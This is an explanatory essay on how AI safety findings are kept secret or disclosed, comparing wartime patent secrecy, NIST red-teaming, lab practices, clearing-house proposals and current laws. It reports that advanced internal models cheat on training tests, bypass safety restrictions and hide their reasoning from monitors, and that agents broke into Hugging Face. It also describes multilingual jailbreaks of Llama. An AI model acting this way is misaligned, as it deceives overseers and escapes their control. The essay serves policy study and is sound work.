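Duplicated research has some value because a second team's result can confirm or correct the first, but only if the teams compare results. If five companies each spend two person-years developing the same test in private, they spend ten person-years in total, and none of them learns whether the others got the same answer.

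Publishing only successful safety tests can be worse than publishing nothing. Suppose ten teams independently test a useless safeguard, and each has a 5% chance of getting a misleadingly good result. The chance that at least one team gets such a result is about 40%. If teams publish only successes, outsiders may read about one success but not the nine failures.

### Secret patents in the Second World War

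In July 1940 Congress allowed the US patent office to order inventors to keep their applications secret if disclosure might harm the country's defence. During the war the office issued these orders for about 11,200 applications, roughly one in 25, on subjects from radar to synthetic rubber. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) studied how the orders affected later inventions.

Gross compared the secret patents from each year with others in the same technical class, then checked whether the difference depended on how long the secrecy had lasted. The length varied because the government lifted most of the remaining orders at once, on November 30, 1945. An invention from 1940 could have been secret for five years and one from mid-1945 for only a few months. Simply comparing secret patents with ordinary ones would be misleading, because officials picked out important inventions.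 The secret patents eventually received more than one and a half times as many citations as typical patents of the same type and year.

He also followed 13,131 patents that officials had considered for secrecy but did not keep secret. These patents did not show the same pattern, which suggests that the results were not due to the kind of invention that caught officials' attention. He excluded the Manhattan Project's patents, which stayed secret after the war.

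Secrecy delayed patents from 1940 and 1941 by an average of about two and a half years, doubling the usual wait. Across the whole sample, longer secrecy had no detectable effect on whether later patents cited an invention. Among inventors without wartime research contracts, however, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited than those from 1940, after Gross allowed for differences between years and technologies.

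That gap came from patents filed three or four years after the secret one, and it later faded. Gross interprets it as a lost generation of follow-up inventions. Other inventors evidently returned to the ideas eventually, so secrecy mostly delayed this knowledge rather than destroying it. NBER's *WWII Policy Kept Patents Secret, Slowed Innovation*, a summary of an earlier version of the study, says that secrecy reduced follow-on invention. That claim is broader than the citation results in the 2022 version.

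Inventors with government research contracts showed no such effect. They could, for example, ask permission to show a secret invention to military suppliers, so private sharing may have protected them. But they also had a government customer, which may have mattered more.

Companies with a larger share of their patent applications under secrecy orders were more likely to stop patenting in the same field, at least until 1960, and the effect was strongest among small companies. Some of them may have kept inventing and relied on trade secrets. Chemical terms from secret patents were almost absent from Du Pont's product catalogues in 1944 and 1946, but by 1949 there was no clear difference.

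The orders seem to have kept the inventions out of public view. Words that first appeared in secret patents did not become much more common in books until 1945. Gross could not measure whether this denied an enemy anything useful, so he identified some drawbacks of secrecy but could not determine whether the benefits outweighed them.

### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in the W76, an American warhead for submarine-launched missiles. The government made the material in the 1980s and later closed the plant. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the warheads, began a programme to refurbish the W76 and needed more Fogbank. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report from Congress's audit agency, says that the government had kept few records of the manufacturing process and that almost everyone who knew it had retired or left.

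Staff reconstructed the process from historical records, and a new plant opened about a year late. In March 2007 they found problems with the final batches. The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* relays the Los Alamos weapons laboratory's explanation that the new Fogbank was too pure. The warhead needed an impurity present in the original, so staff changed the process to keep it. The original makers may not have known that the impurity mattered, in which case even good records might not have mentioned it.

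The first refurbished warhead was finished in September 2008, a year late. GAO puts the extra cost at $69 million: $22 million to solve the production problems, $23 million to develop a substitute and $24 million to keep an assembly plant ready during the delay.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that GAO's report shows bad management, not a lack of expertise. GAO does blame management, because officials identified the risk in 2000 and then failed to carry out their plan to address it. But they needed that plan partly because they had lost the knowledge.

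Secrecy was only part of the cause, since ordinary factories also lose manufacturing knowledge. But it did limit how many people could have preserved the process. Suppose five people know a process and each has a 15% chance of leaving every year. The chance that all five have left after ten years is 33%. With 50 people, it is less than one in 50,000. These figures assume that people leave independently, but closing a plant can scatter everyone at once. An AI company that dissolves a safety team similarly risks losing whatever the team never wrote down.

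### What AI companies keep unpublished

Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who had recently left OpenAI, wrote in *Reflections on OpenAI* (July 2025) that most of the company's safety work goes unpublished and that it should release more. He had direct experience of the company, but he had worked on its coding tool, and he gave no figures. Counting OpenAI's published safety papers wouldn't test his claim, because outsiders don't know how many results it left unpublished.

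The evidence about Google DeepMind is more detailed but comes from unnamed people. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) says the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the company had made it harder to publish research, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists. According to the part of the article reproduced in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), "strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One current researcher could not imagine the company now releasing its papers on the transformer, the design behind most modern language models.

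The six-month embargo is long for a field where the leading model has typically kept its place for about seven weeks, but it seems to have been aimed at commercially valuable work, which is often not about safety. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* says that, according to researchers, DeepMind also held back work that showed Google's models performing worse and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. If so, that is more worrying for safety, because outsiders would get too favourable a picture of both companies' models.

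Stricter publication rules may also have led researchers to leave DeepMind. Fortune's *Google DeepMind losing talent to rival AI labs, startups, new data show* (2026) reports figures from Zeki, which tracks the movement of AI researchers and engineers. DeepMind was hiring about two for every one who left, down from roughly 12. Of those who left over the previous year, 60% went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. Zeki's researchers think the publication rules may have made DeepMind less attractive, though the evidence is only that the two changes happened at about the same time. People who leave take unpublished knowledge with them, so rules that drive researchers to rivals could spread some of the knowledge they are meant to withhold.

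Governments also withhold safety research. In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days trying to get past the safeguards of several AI systems, in an exercise run by NIST and the company Humane Intelligence. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* says they found 139 new ways to do so. They also found that some categories in NIST's framework for assessing AI risks were too vague to use.

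NIST never published the completed report. People familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials wanted to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration, but one former NIST employee said that releasing such studies had already been "very difficult" under President Biden. NIST declined to comment, so the explanation relies on unnamed sources. Representatives of the companies attended the exercise and could have taken the findings home. Other developers, and other organisations that use the framework, would have had to find the same problems themselves.

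### Can companies separate safety from capability?

Companies have several reasons to keep safety work private:

- **Commercial value.** Customers want reliable systems, so a better safeguard can be a selling point. Sandhaus and colleagues (2025) found a similar motive among self-driving car companies, which were reluctant to share crash data partly because they saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage.
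- **Misuse.** A detailed account of how to get past a safeguard helps attackers until somebody repairs it.
- **Contaminated tests.** If a company publishes the questions in a safety test, they may end up in the training data of later models. A good score might then show only that the model had already seen the answers.
- **Effort.** Writing a paper takes researchers away from other work, and many results are small or negative.

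The last three reasons for withholding safety results justify less secrecy than they seem to. The risk of misuse is a good reason to withhold a working attack, but a much weaker reason to withhold how often a safeguard fails. A company can keep test questions private and still publish the scores, and it can report a negative result in a page instead of a full paper. Commercial value is a harder obstacle to overcome, because almost any useful safety result could help a competitor.

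A rule that companies should publish safety research and withhold capability research would be difficult to apply because some research advances both. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Researchers developed this method partly to make AI systems do what people want, and it then helped turn language models into commercial chatbots. Methods for supervising AI on tasks that are too hard for people to check can also help companies train more capable systems.

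Within a single project, it is easier to publish some parts and withhold others. In the NIST exercise, researchers writing in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati could get Meta's Llama model to give information about joining terrorist groups. Other developers can learn from this finding to test their safeguards in more languages. The finding also helps attackers, but much less than the exact prompts would.

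### Sharing without publishing

Companies can also share safety knowledge with one another privately. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced that its members had signed an agreement to exchange information about weaknesses in advanced AI systems, threats to them, and capabilities that could cause serious harm. The full agreement is not public, so outsiders can't tell what members must share, how much they have shared, or what happens to a member that shares nothing.

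An arrangement like this could reduce duplication while keeping dangerous details away from most attackers. Gross's finding that longer secrecy did not harm contractors' inventions gives some reason for optimism. But members of an industry group may share blind spots, and university researchers and smaller companies don't receive the information.

OpenAI and Anthropic tried a more open form of cooperation in the summer of 2025. Each ran its own safety tests on the other's models, with some safeguards relaxed, and both published their results that August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude models it tested declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more but made more mistakes.

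This is a useful way to check safety knowledge, because a company tests for the problems it already worries about and a rival's tests may expose others. But both companies tested models that the public could already use, so the exercise provided no outside check on their unreleased models.

### What outsiders learn about internal models

On November 24, 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted the companies could safely release their most capable models. Axios spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal discussions, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. The companies were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and some employees wanted to stop training new ones.

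The employees said one main problem is that more capable models get better at cheating on the tests used in reinforcement learning, including by bypassing safety restrictions. The other is that the most advanced internal models reportedly hide their reasoning or show a misleading version to the people monitoring them.

The Axios report has many sources, about two dozen, but worried employees have more reason than others to talk to a reporter, so it can't show what share of the staff agrees with them. The companies confirmed only part of the story. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post about the report, adds that Anthropic pointed to delays in training a recent model to allow for more security. In these accounts, neither company addresses whether its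 models hide their reasoning.

Companies also use models that they don't release. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report describing an unreleased "Model 2", which staff used "heavily" for coding, longer autonomous tasks and generating data. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026), Anthropic called the model a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks and said it had no plans to release it. The report is better evidence than an anonymous account because the company put it in writing. Outsiders can learn from it that the model exists, roughly how good it is and what staff use it for, but they can't test the model.

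If a developer publishes nothing about an internal model, outsiders may learn about it only when something goes wrong. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* says that Axios linked unreleased models to the July 2026 hack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Business Today also reports that one option under consideration is limited access through business, scientific and mathematical applications. That would give outsiders some experience of the models, though some failures might never appear in those uses.

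Parekh thinks employees also see more because they use far more computing power. One research run at Anthropic produced 31 million tokens (words or pieces of words) in about 36 hours. He estimates that a $200-a-month subscription to a public model allows about 3 million in the same time. If a failure happened once every 10 million tokens on average, a researcher would have a 95% chance of seeing it in the Anthropic run and a 26% chance with the subscription. But Parekh puts the cost of the larger run at about $1,250 at list prices, which many universities could afford. The bigger obstacle for outside researchers is that they can't use the unreleased model at all.

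A company can withhold a model and still publish how it fails. If an internal model has learned to write misleading explanations of its reasoning, other companies that rely on reading such explanations need to know, and they can act on the warning without the model or its training recipe. Rivals training similar models may well run into the same problem and could easily miss it, because the explanations would look fine.

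## Which disclosure rules have been proposed for AI, and would they work?

Researchers have proposed four main kinds of disclosure rule for AI: open publication by default, review before publication, restricted access for vetted users, and a clearing house that receives reports of dangerous capabilities and warns defenders before the public. Only a clearing house could routinely notice that two laboratories are keeping the same capability secret, but no government seems to have set one up for AI capabilities. The newest laws mostly require developers to report incidents, but an unreleased model can have a dangerous capability for months without causing an incident.

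### When publication helps defenders more than attackers

Shevlane and Dafoe offer a way to compare what attackers and defenders gain from a publication. The gain to attackers depends on how many would otherwise have discovered the result themselves or got it from one another. It also depends on how many of the rest could use it, since some attackers don't read research and others lack the money or skill to turn a paper into a working attack. The gain to defenders depends on whether they already knew about the danger, how many people would start working on a solution, whether a good solution exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it.

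Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that 100 criminal groups want to exploit a flaw in a web browser. Thirty would find it by themselves, 35 could use it only if somebody published it, and 35 couldn't use it even then. Without publication, 30 groups can attack all the browser's users. Publication raises the number of groups to 65 but also leads to a patch that protects 95% of users. If the harm is proportional to the number of attackers times the share of users still exposed, publication cuts it by 89%.

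Suppose the result is an AI program that imitates people's voices over the phone, and only 10% of people take effective precautions after hearing about it. The same 65 groups can attack the other 90%, so publication nearly doubles the harm. With these numbers of attackers, publication reduces the harm only if it protects more than 54% of people.

Detection software might protect more people from fake voices, but Shevlane and Dafoe warn that it might mean monitoring private calls and tolerating false alarms about real speakers. Attackers can also adapt by discarding the fakes that a detector catches. When the Grover team did this with fake articles, using its own detector, the remaining articles were harder to detect.

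Parallel discovery strengthens the case for publishing. If 60 of the 100 groups would have found the result anyway and publication helps only another 20, publication reduces the harm as long as it protects more than 25% of people. The number of groups that would have found it anyway is probably the hardest of these figures to estimate.

Researchers also have better options than publishing everything at once or saying nothing. If they tell the browser's maker first, and users install the patch before the details come out, only the original 30 groups can attack the remaining 5% of users. Shevlane and Dafoe add that researchers could prepare defensive tools and favour publishing those over the rest. Neither option helps much when no good defence exists. In one of their examples, publishing uranium enrichment research in the 1960s would have helped countries destroy one another's cities but not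 build better bunkers.

### The unilateralist's curse

Groups that hold the same result may each weigh these factors carefully and still disagree. Suppose five laboratories hold a result that would do more harm than good if it came out, and each has an independent 20% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. Any one of them can publish alone, so the chance that somebody does is

$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 67\%.$$

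Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. It can arise even if all five laboratories care only about the public good, because the most optimistic one makes the decision.

The paper suggests that groups in this position should discuss the decision, become more reluctant to act alone, or accept a collective decision. If each laboratory in the example cut its chance of error to 5% by being more cautious, the chance of publication would fall to 23%. If publication instead required a majority of the five, the chance would fall to 6%.

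Requiring all five to agree would be safer still, but it would suppress many harmless results. If a result is safe and each laboratory independently has an 80% chance of recognising this, all five would agree to publish only 33% of the time, whereas a majority would agree 94% of the time.

These figures assume that the laboratories make mistakes independently. If they use the same tests and have the same blind spots, they will tend to make the same mistakes. The chance of publication is then closer to 20%, and voting hardly reduces it.

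The laboratories also need to know about one another before they can vote. After a secret parallel discovery, they usually don't know about one another, so each can only be more cautious on its own. A clearing house could put them in touch.

### Openness and races

Open publication also affects how fast laboratories race. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom argued that sharing AI research spreads its benefits and makes it harder for one group to monopolise them. But sharing also lets other groups catch up with the leader. A laboratory six months ahead can spend three months on safety tests and still finish first, but a laboratory one month ahead cannot. Bostrom was more favourable to openness about safety methods and a laboratory's goals and plans.

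Knowing about rivals' progress may also make a race more dangerous. In the mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice*, by Bostrom, Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman, teams could take greater risks when they knew more about one another's capabilities. This is a reason to be cautious about telling two laboratories that they have made the same discovery.

Both arguments are theoretical. Companies now often announce what their models can do without publishing their methods. In a race, this may be worse than either publishing the methods or saying nothing, because rivals learn that they are behind without learning anything about how to make the system safe.

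### Comparing the proposals

| Proposal | Who learns of the result | When | Who decides | Who gets credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open publication by default | Everyone | When the paper is ready | The authors | The first to publish |
| Review before publication | Reviewers, then usually everyone | After the review | A laboratory, conference or journal | The first to publish, so a slow review can cost authors priority |
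| Restricted access | Vetted users | When they get approval | The developer or an independent body | The developer, which can still announce the result |
| Clearing house | A coordinator, then defenders, then the public | Soon after discovery for the coordinator, with no fixed date for the public | Officials decide whom to warn | No settled rule |

Open publication is the easiest rule to follow and the best for checking results. But it gives defenders no head start, so it suits results that are harmless or that attackers already have.

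In *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include companies and research groups, recommended that research managers consider harmful consequences early in a project and praise researchers who identify them. It also recommended that conferences and journals consider these consequences in peer review, with a separate process for risky papers.

Early review inside a laboratory could make a difference because the laboratory can still change the project. Conference review usually comes too late in AI, because researchers often post a draft online before the reviewers have read it. Conference reviewers also never see work that a company doesn't submit. A journal could protect authors' priority during review by printing the original submission date, as Breit arranged for the wartime physics papers.

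Restricted access works best for things that people can't easily rebuild, such as a large trained model. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, and Microsoft restricted access to the data from its protein study. But a restriction binds only the laboratory that imposes it. A second laboratory with the same capability can release it to everyone, and the two laboratories might not know about each other until that happens.

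### How a clearing house would work

A detailed plan for a clearing house appeared in June 2024. Its designers interviewed 66 experts and adapted coordinated disclosure from software security. They wanted the US Congress to create the coordinating office, which would work like this:

1. A developer, an outside tester or a government evaluator finds that an AI model has a dangerous capability, ideally before the model's release.
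2. The finder sends the coordinator a report on the tests, the results and the planned safeguards. The report leaves out the model's design, training data and training methods, which are trade secrets that thieves would want.
3. The coordinator decides how urgent the report is. The designers suggest adapting a system that the US cybersecurity agency CISA uses for software flaws, whose categories include "track", "attend" and "act".
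4. The coordinator sends the report to a working group of defenders. CISA would lead on hacking and the health department on biological weapons. The coordinator's own staff would lead on dangers that fit no existing agency, such as models that act without human control.
5. The working group checks the result and prepares a defence. It could ask the developer to tighten security, or to use the model to find flaws in power grids and other critical systems. It could also order tests of similar models to see whether they have the same capability.
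6. The public learns about the capability later. The plan doesn't say when.

The designers expected 100 to 1,000 reports a year, mostly from five to ten companies, and estimated that the office would need 15 staff and about $8 million a year. At 1,000 reports, each employee would handle slightly more than one a week. That workload seems manageable if companies report only that a model can find software flaws, but not if they report each flaw it finds. Anthropic alone was reporting about 21 flaws a day to open-source maintainers in 2026, or nearly 7,700 a year.

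Gold Eagle, the US programme for software flaws, already does part of this work, but collecting flaws doesn't necessarily reveal the capabilities of the models that found them.

The plan also needs clearer definitions. Many of the experts independently complained that "dual-use capability" was too vague, which could lead companies to report almost everything or almost nothing. Testers also need legal protection, because someone who gets a model to produce nuclear secrets, for example, might break the law by receiving them.

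The designers' example of a successful case may be too optimistic because it relies on a one-year lead. A company reports during training that its model is unusually good at attacking critical infrastructure, and government agencies and the company use the model to find and repair the worst flaws. When a hostile country develops a similar model a year later, its attacks achieve very little. Anthropic's lead with Mythos Preview seems to have lasted only weeks or months, depending on the threat.

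### When two laboratories report the same finding

The plan's structure suggests a procedure for duplicate reports, though the plan doesn't state one. Suppose laboratory A reports that its model can break a widely used form of encryption, and laboratory B sends a similar report two months later.

The coordinator first has to work out whether the findings match. The standard report might not show this, because it focuses on test results and leaves out methods that companies consider secret. Two models could break the same encryption through different weaknesses, or attack different systems with the same mathematics. The working group would probably have to ask each laboratory for a demonstration on a test key, and perhaps for the attack itself.

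If the findings match, the coordinator should expect a third discovery sooner. Suppose it initially thought the result was equally likely to be easy or hard to reproduce. If the result is easy, each rival has a 60% chance of finding it within three months, and if it is hard, each has a 10% chance. Before B's report, the coordinator would give a third laboratory, C, a 35% chance of finding the result within three months. B's report raises the probability that the result is easy to reproduce from 50% to 86%, which raises C's chance to 53%.

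Defenders should then get an earlier deadline, even if their repairs are less thorough. If the findings don't match, the coordinator has two weaknesses to fix and much less evidence that others will find either one.

The coordinator must also decide whether to tell A and B about each other. If it tells them, they can agree on a publication date and avoid the unilateralist's curse. But each also learns that a rival has caught up, which might make both hurry. A reasonable compromise is to tell each laboratory that another group has a matching result, but not which group or how it got there. They would have little reason to race for priority if the coordinator had given each a dated receipt, which, like a published cryptographic hash, would prove that the laboratory had its result by that date.

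The plan gives defenders information and time, but it includes no general power to forbid publication, so B can still publish if it disagrees with the coordinator.

OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily followed a similar procedure when they consulted the US government about the weaknesses in internet cryptography. It worked without a formal clearing house, but this was an easy case because both companies already wanted to cooperate.

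### What current law requires

The 2024 plan could have built on Executive Order 14110, which required some developers to report safety test results to the US government but has since been rescinded. Even while the order was in force, the plan's designers doubted that its legal basis could support permanent reporting, because the government had mostly used that authority for limited surveys of the defence industry. US state and European rules now require some reports, but they only partly cover capabilities in unreleased models.

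| Rule | Who receives reports | How fast | Does it cover a capability in an unreleased model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days for incidents; usually every three months for summaries of risks from internal use | Partly, through the summaries |
| New York's RAISE Act | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours for incidents | Probably not through incident reports, unless the capability leads to an incident |
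| EU code of practice | The EU's AI Office | 2 to 15 days for serious incidents; by release for reports on a model's risks | Usually only when the developer is about to release the model |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

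Most of the listed incidents involve actual harm, such as a theft of model weights that leads to injury. The exception is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A dangerous capability alone does not count as an incident.

Another California rule comes closer to covering such capabilities. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, lawmakers replaced a requirement to publish these assessments with one to submit confidential summaries.

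The summaries could still miss a case like the cryptographic weaknesses. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It counts a cyberattack only if the model carries it out with no meaningful human oversight. An attack that a model discovered but a criminal carried out might therefore fall outside the definition, regardless of the damage.

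The summaries may also fail to reach defenders. The law explicitly lets state officials pass incident reports to the federal government, but it gives no such permission for internal-use summaries and requires officials to limit access to them. Three months is also a long wait if a rival may have the same capability within weeks.

Employees may provide an earlier warning. California protects staff responsible for managing these risks if they have reasonable cause to report a specific and substantial danger to the state's attorney general or a federal authority, even when the model is unreleased. Lawmakers removed contractors from this protection, although outside testers are among those most likely to find a dangerous capability.

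New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Davis Polk explains that frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the Department of Financial Services. They have 72 hours to do so, compared with 15 days in California. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that negotiators kept the 72-hour limit but dropped whistleblower protections and outside audits. A shorter deadline for reporting incidents doesn't help much with disclosing a capability that has not yet harmed anyone.

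The European Union published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing is voluntary and helps companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For each of the most capable models, signatories send the AI Office a risk report by the time they put the model on the market. The Act also requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed, or will pass, $10^{25}$ operations in training. This notice can come before release, but it covers the model's size rather than its capabilities. The Act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, so it may not apply to a model that a laboratory uses only internally.

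OpenAI and Anthropic mention no legal duty in their account of how they came to report the cryptographic weaknesses. More formal rules may follow. ČT24's *OpenAI a Anthropic zrychlí zavádění pojistek před zneužitím svých systémů AI* reports that AI companies also met US officials that week to discuss coordinated oversight of AI.

### Objections and replies

A government that receives early reports could keep them for its own attacks. The NSA's long silence about differential cryptanalysis shows that this worry is realistic, even though the agency also helped protect DES against the method. The clearing house's designers suggest that governments could signal that they won't turn a reported capability into a weapon, but other countries would struggle to verify such a promise.

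A fixed date for publication would be a stronger safeguard, since officials would have to justify every extension. The coordinator could also be outside government, as CERT/CC is for software flaws. The designers see this as a fallback, partly because of the security needed to protect such reports. They also want the office's funding and staffing to keep it independent. It would need independence from companies as well as government, because it could become too close to the five to ten companies that send it most of its reports.

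Companies may also fear that sharing test results with rivals, or agreeing to delay a release, would look like illegal cooperation under competition law. In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that sharing information about cyber threats would not usually break competition law. The clearing house proposal includes a similar, limited exemption for AI safety information.

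Reporting a new AI capability is only partly comparable to reporting a computer virus, because it reveals much more about a company's products to rivals. Sending reports to a coordinator instead of directly to competitors would avoid most of this problem. An agreement to delay releases would still need legal approval, since companies could use it to limit competition.

American rules also can't stop groups in other countries from making or publishing the same discovery. This is a good reason not to rely on secrecy for long, but it is a weak argument against early reporting, because defenders need the warning more when foreign groups are likely to succeed soon. The clearing house's designers suggest that the United States could share reports with close allies. That would protect more people, though each new recipient makes a leak more likely. It also wouldn't help other countries, whose hospitals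 and banks may use the same software.

Finally, a company may call a result dangerous when it mainly wants to keep it from competitors. Outsiders can't easily tell when this happens, and the reported six-month embargo on some of Google DeepMind's papers suggests that commercial secrecy is common enough to worry about. SB 53 partly addresses this problem. A developer may remove trade secrets and security details from the documents it must publish, but it must generally describe what it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. The law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

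The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill. That is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the large developers it applies to, which is too little to deter a company from hiding a valuable method.

A better test of why a company is withholding a result is whether it shares the result with vetted defenders. A company worried about misuse has good reason to let them see it under a confidentiality agreement. If it refuses and can't explain why, it is probably protecting its business.
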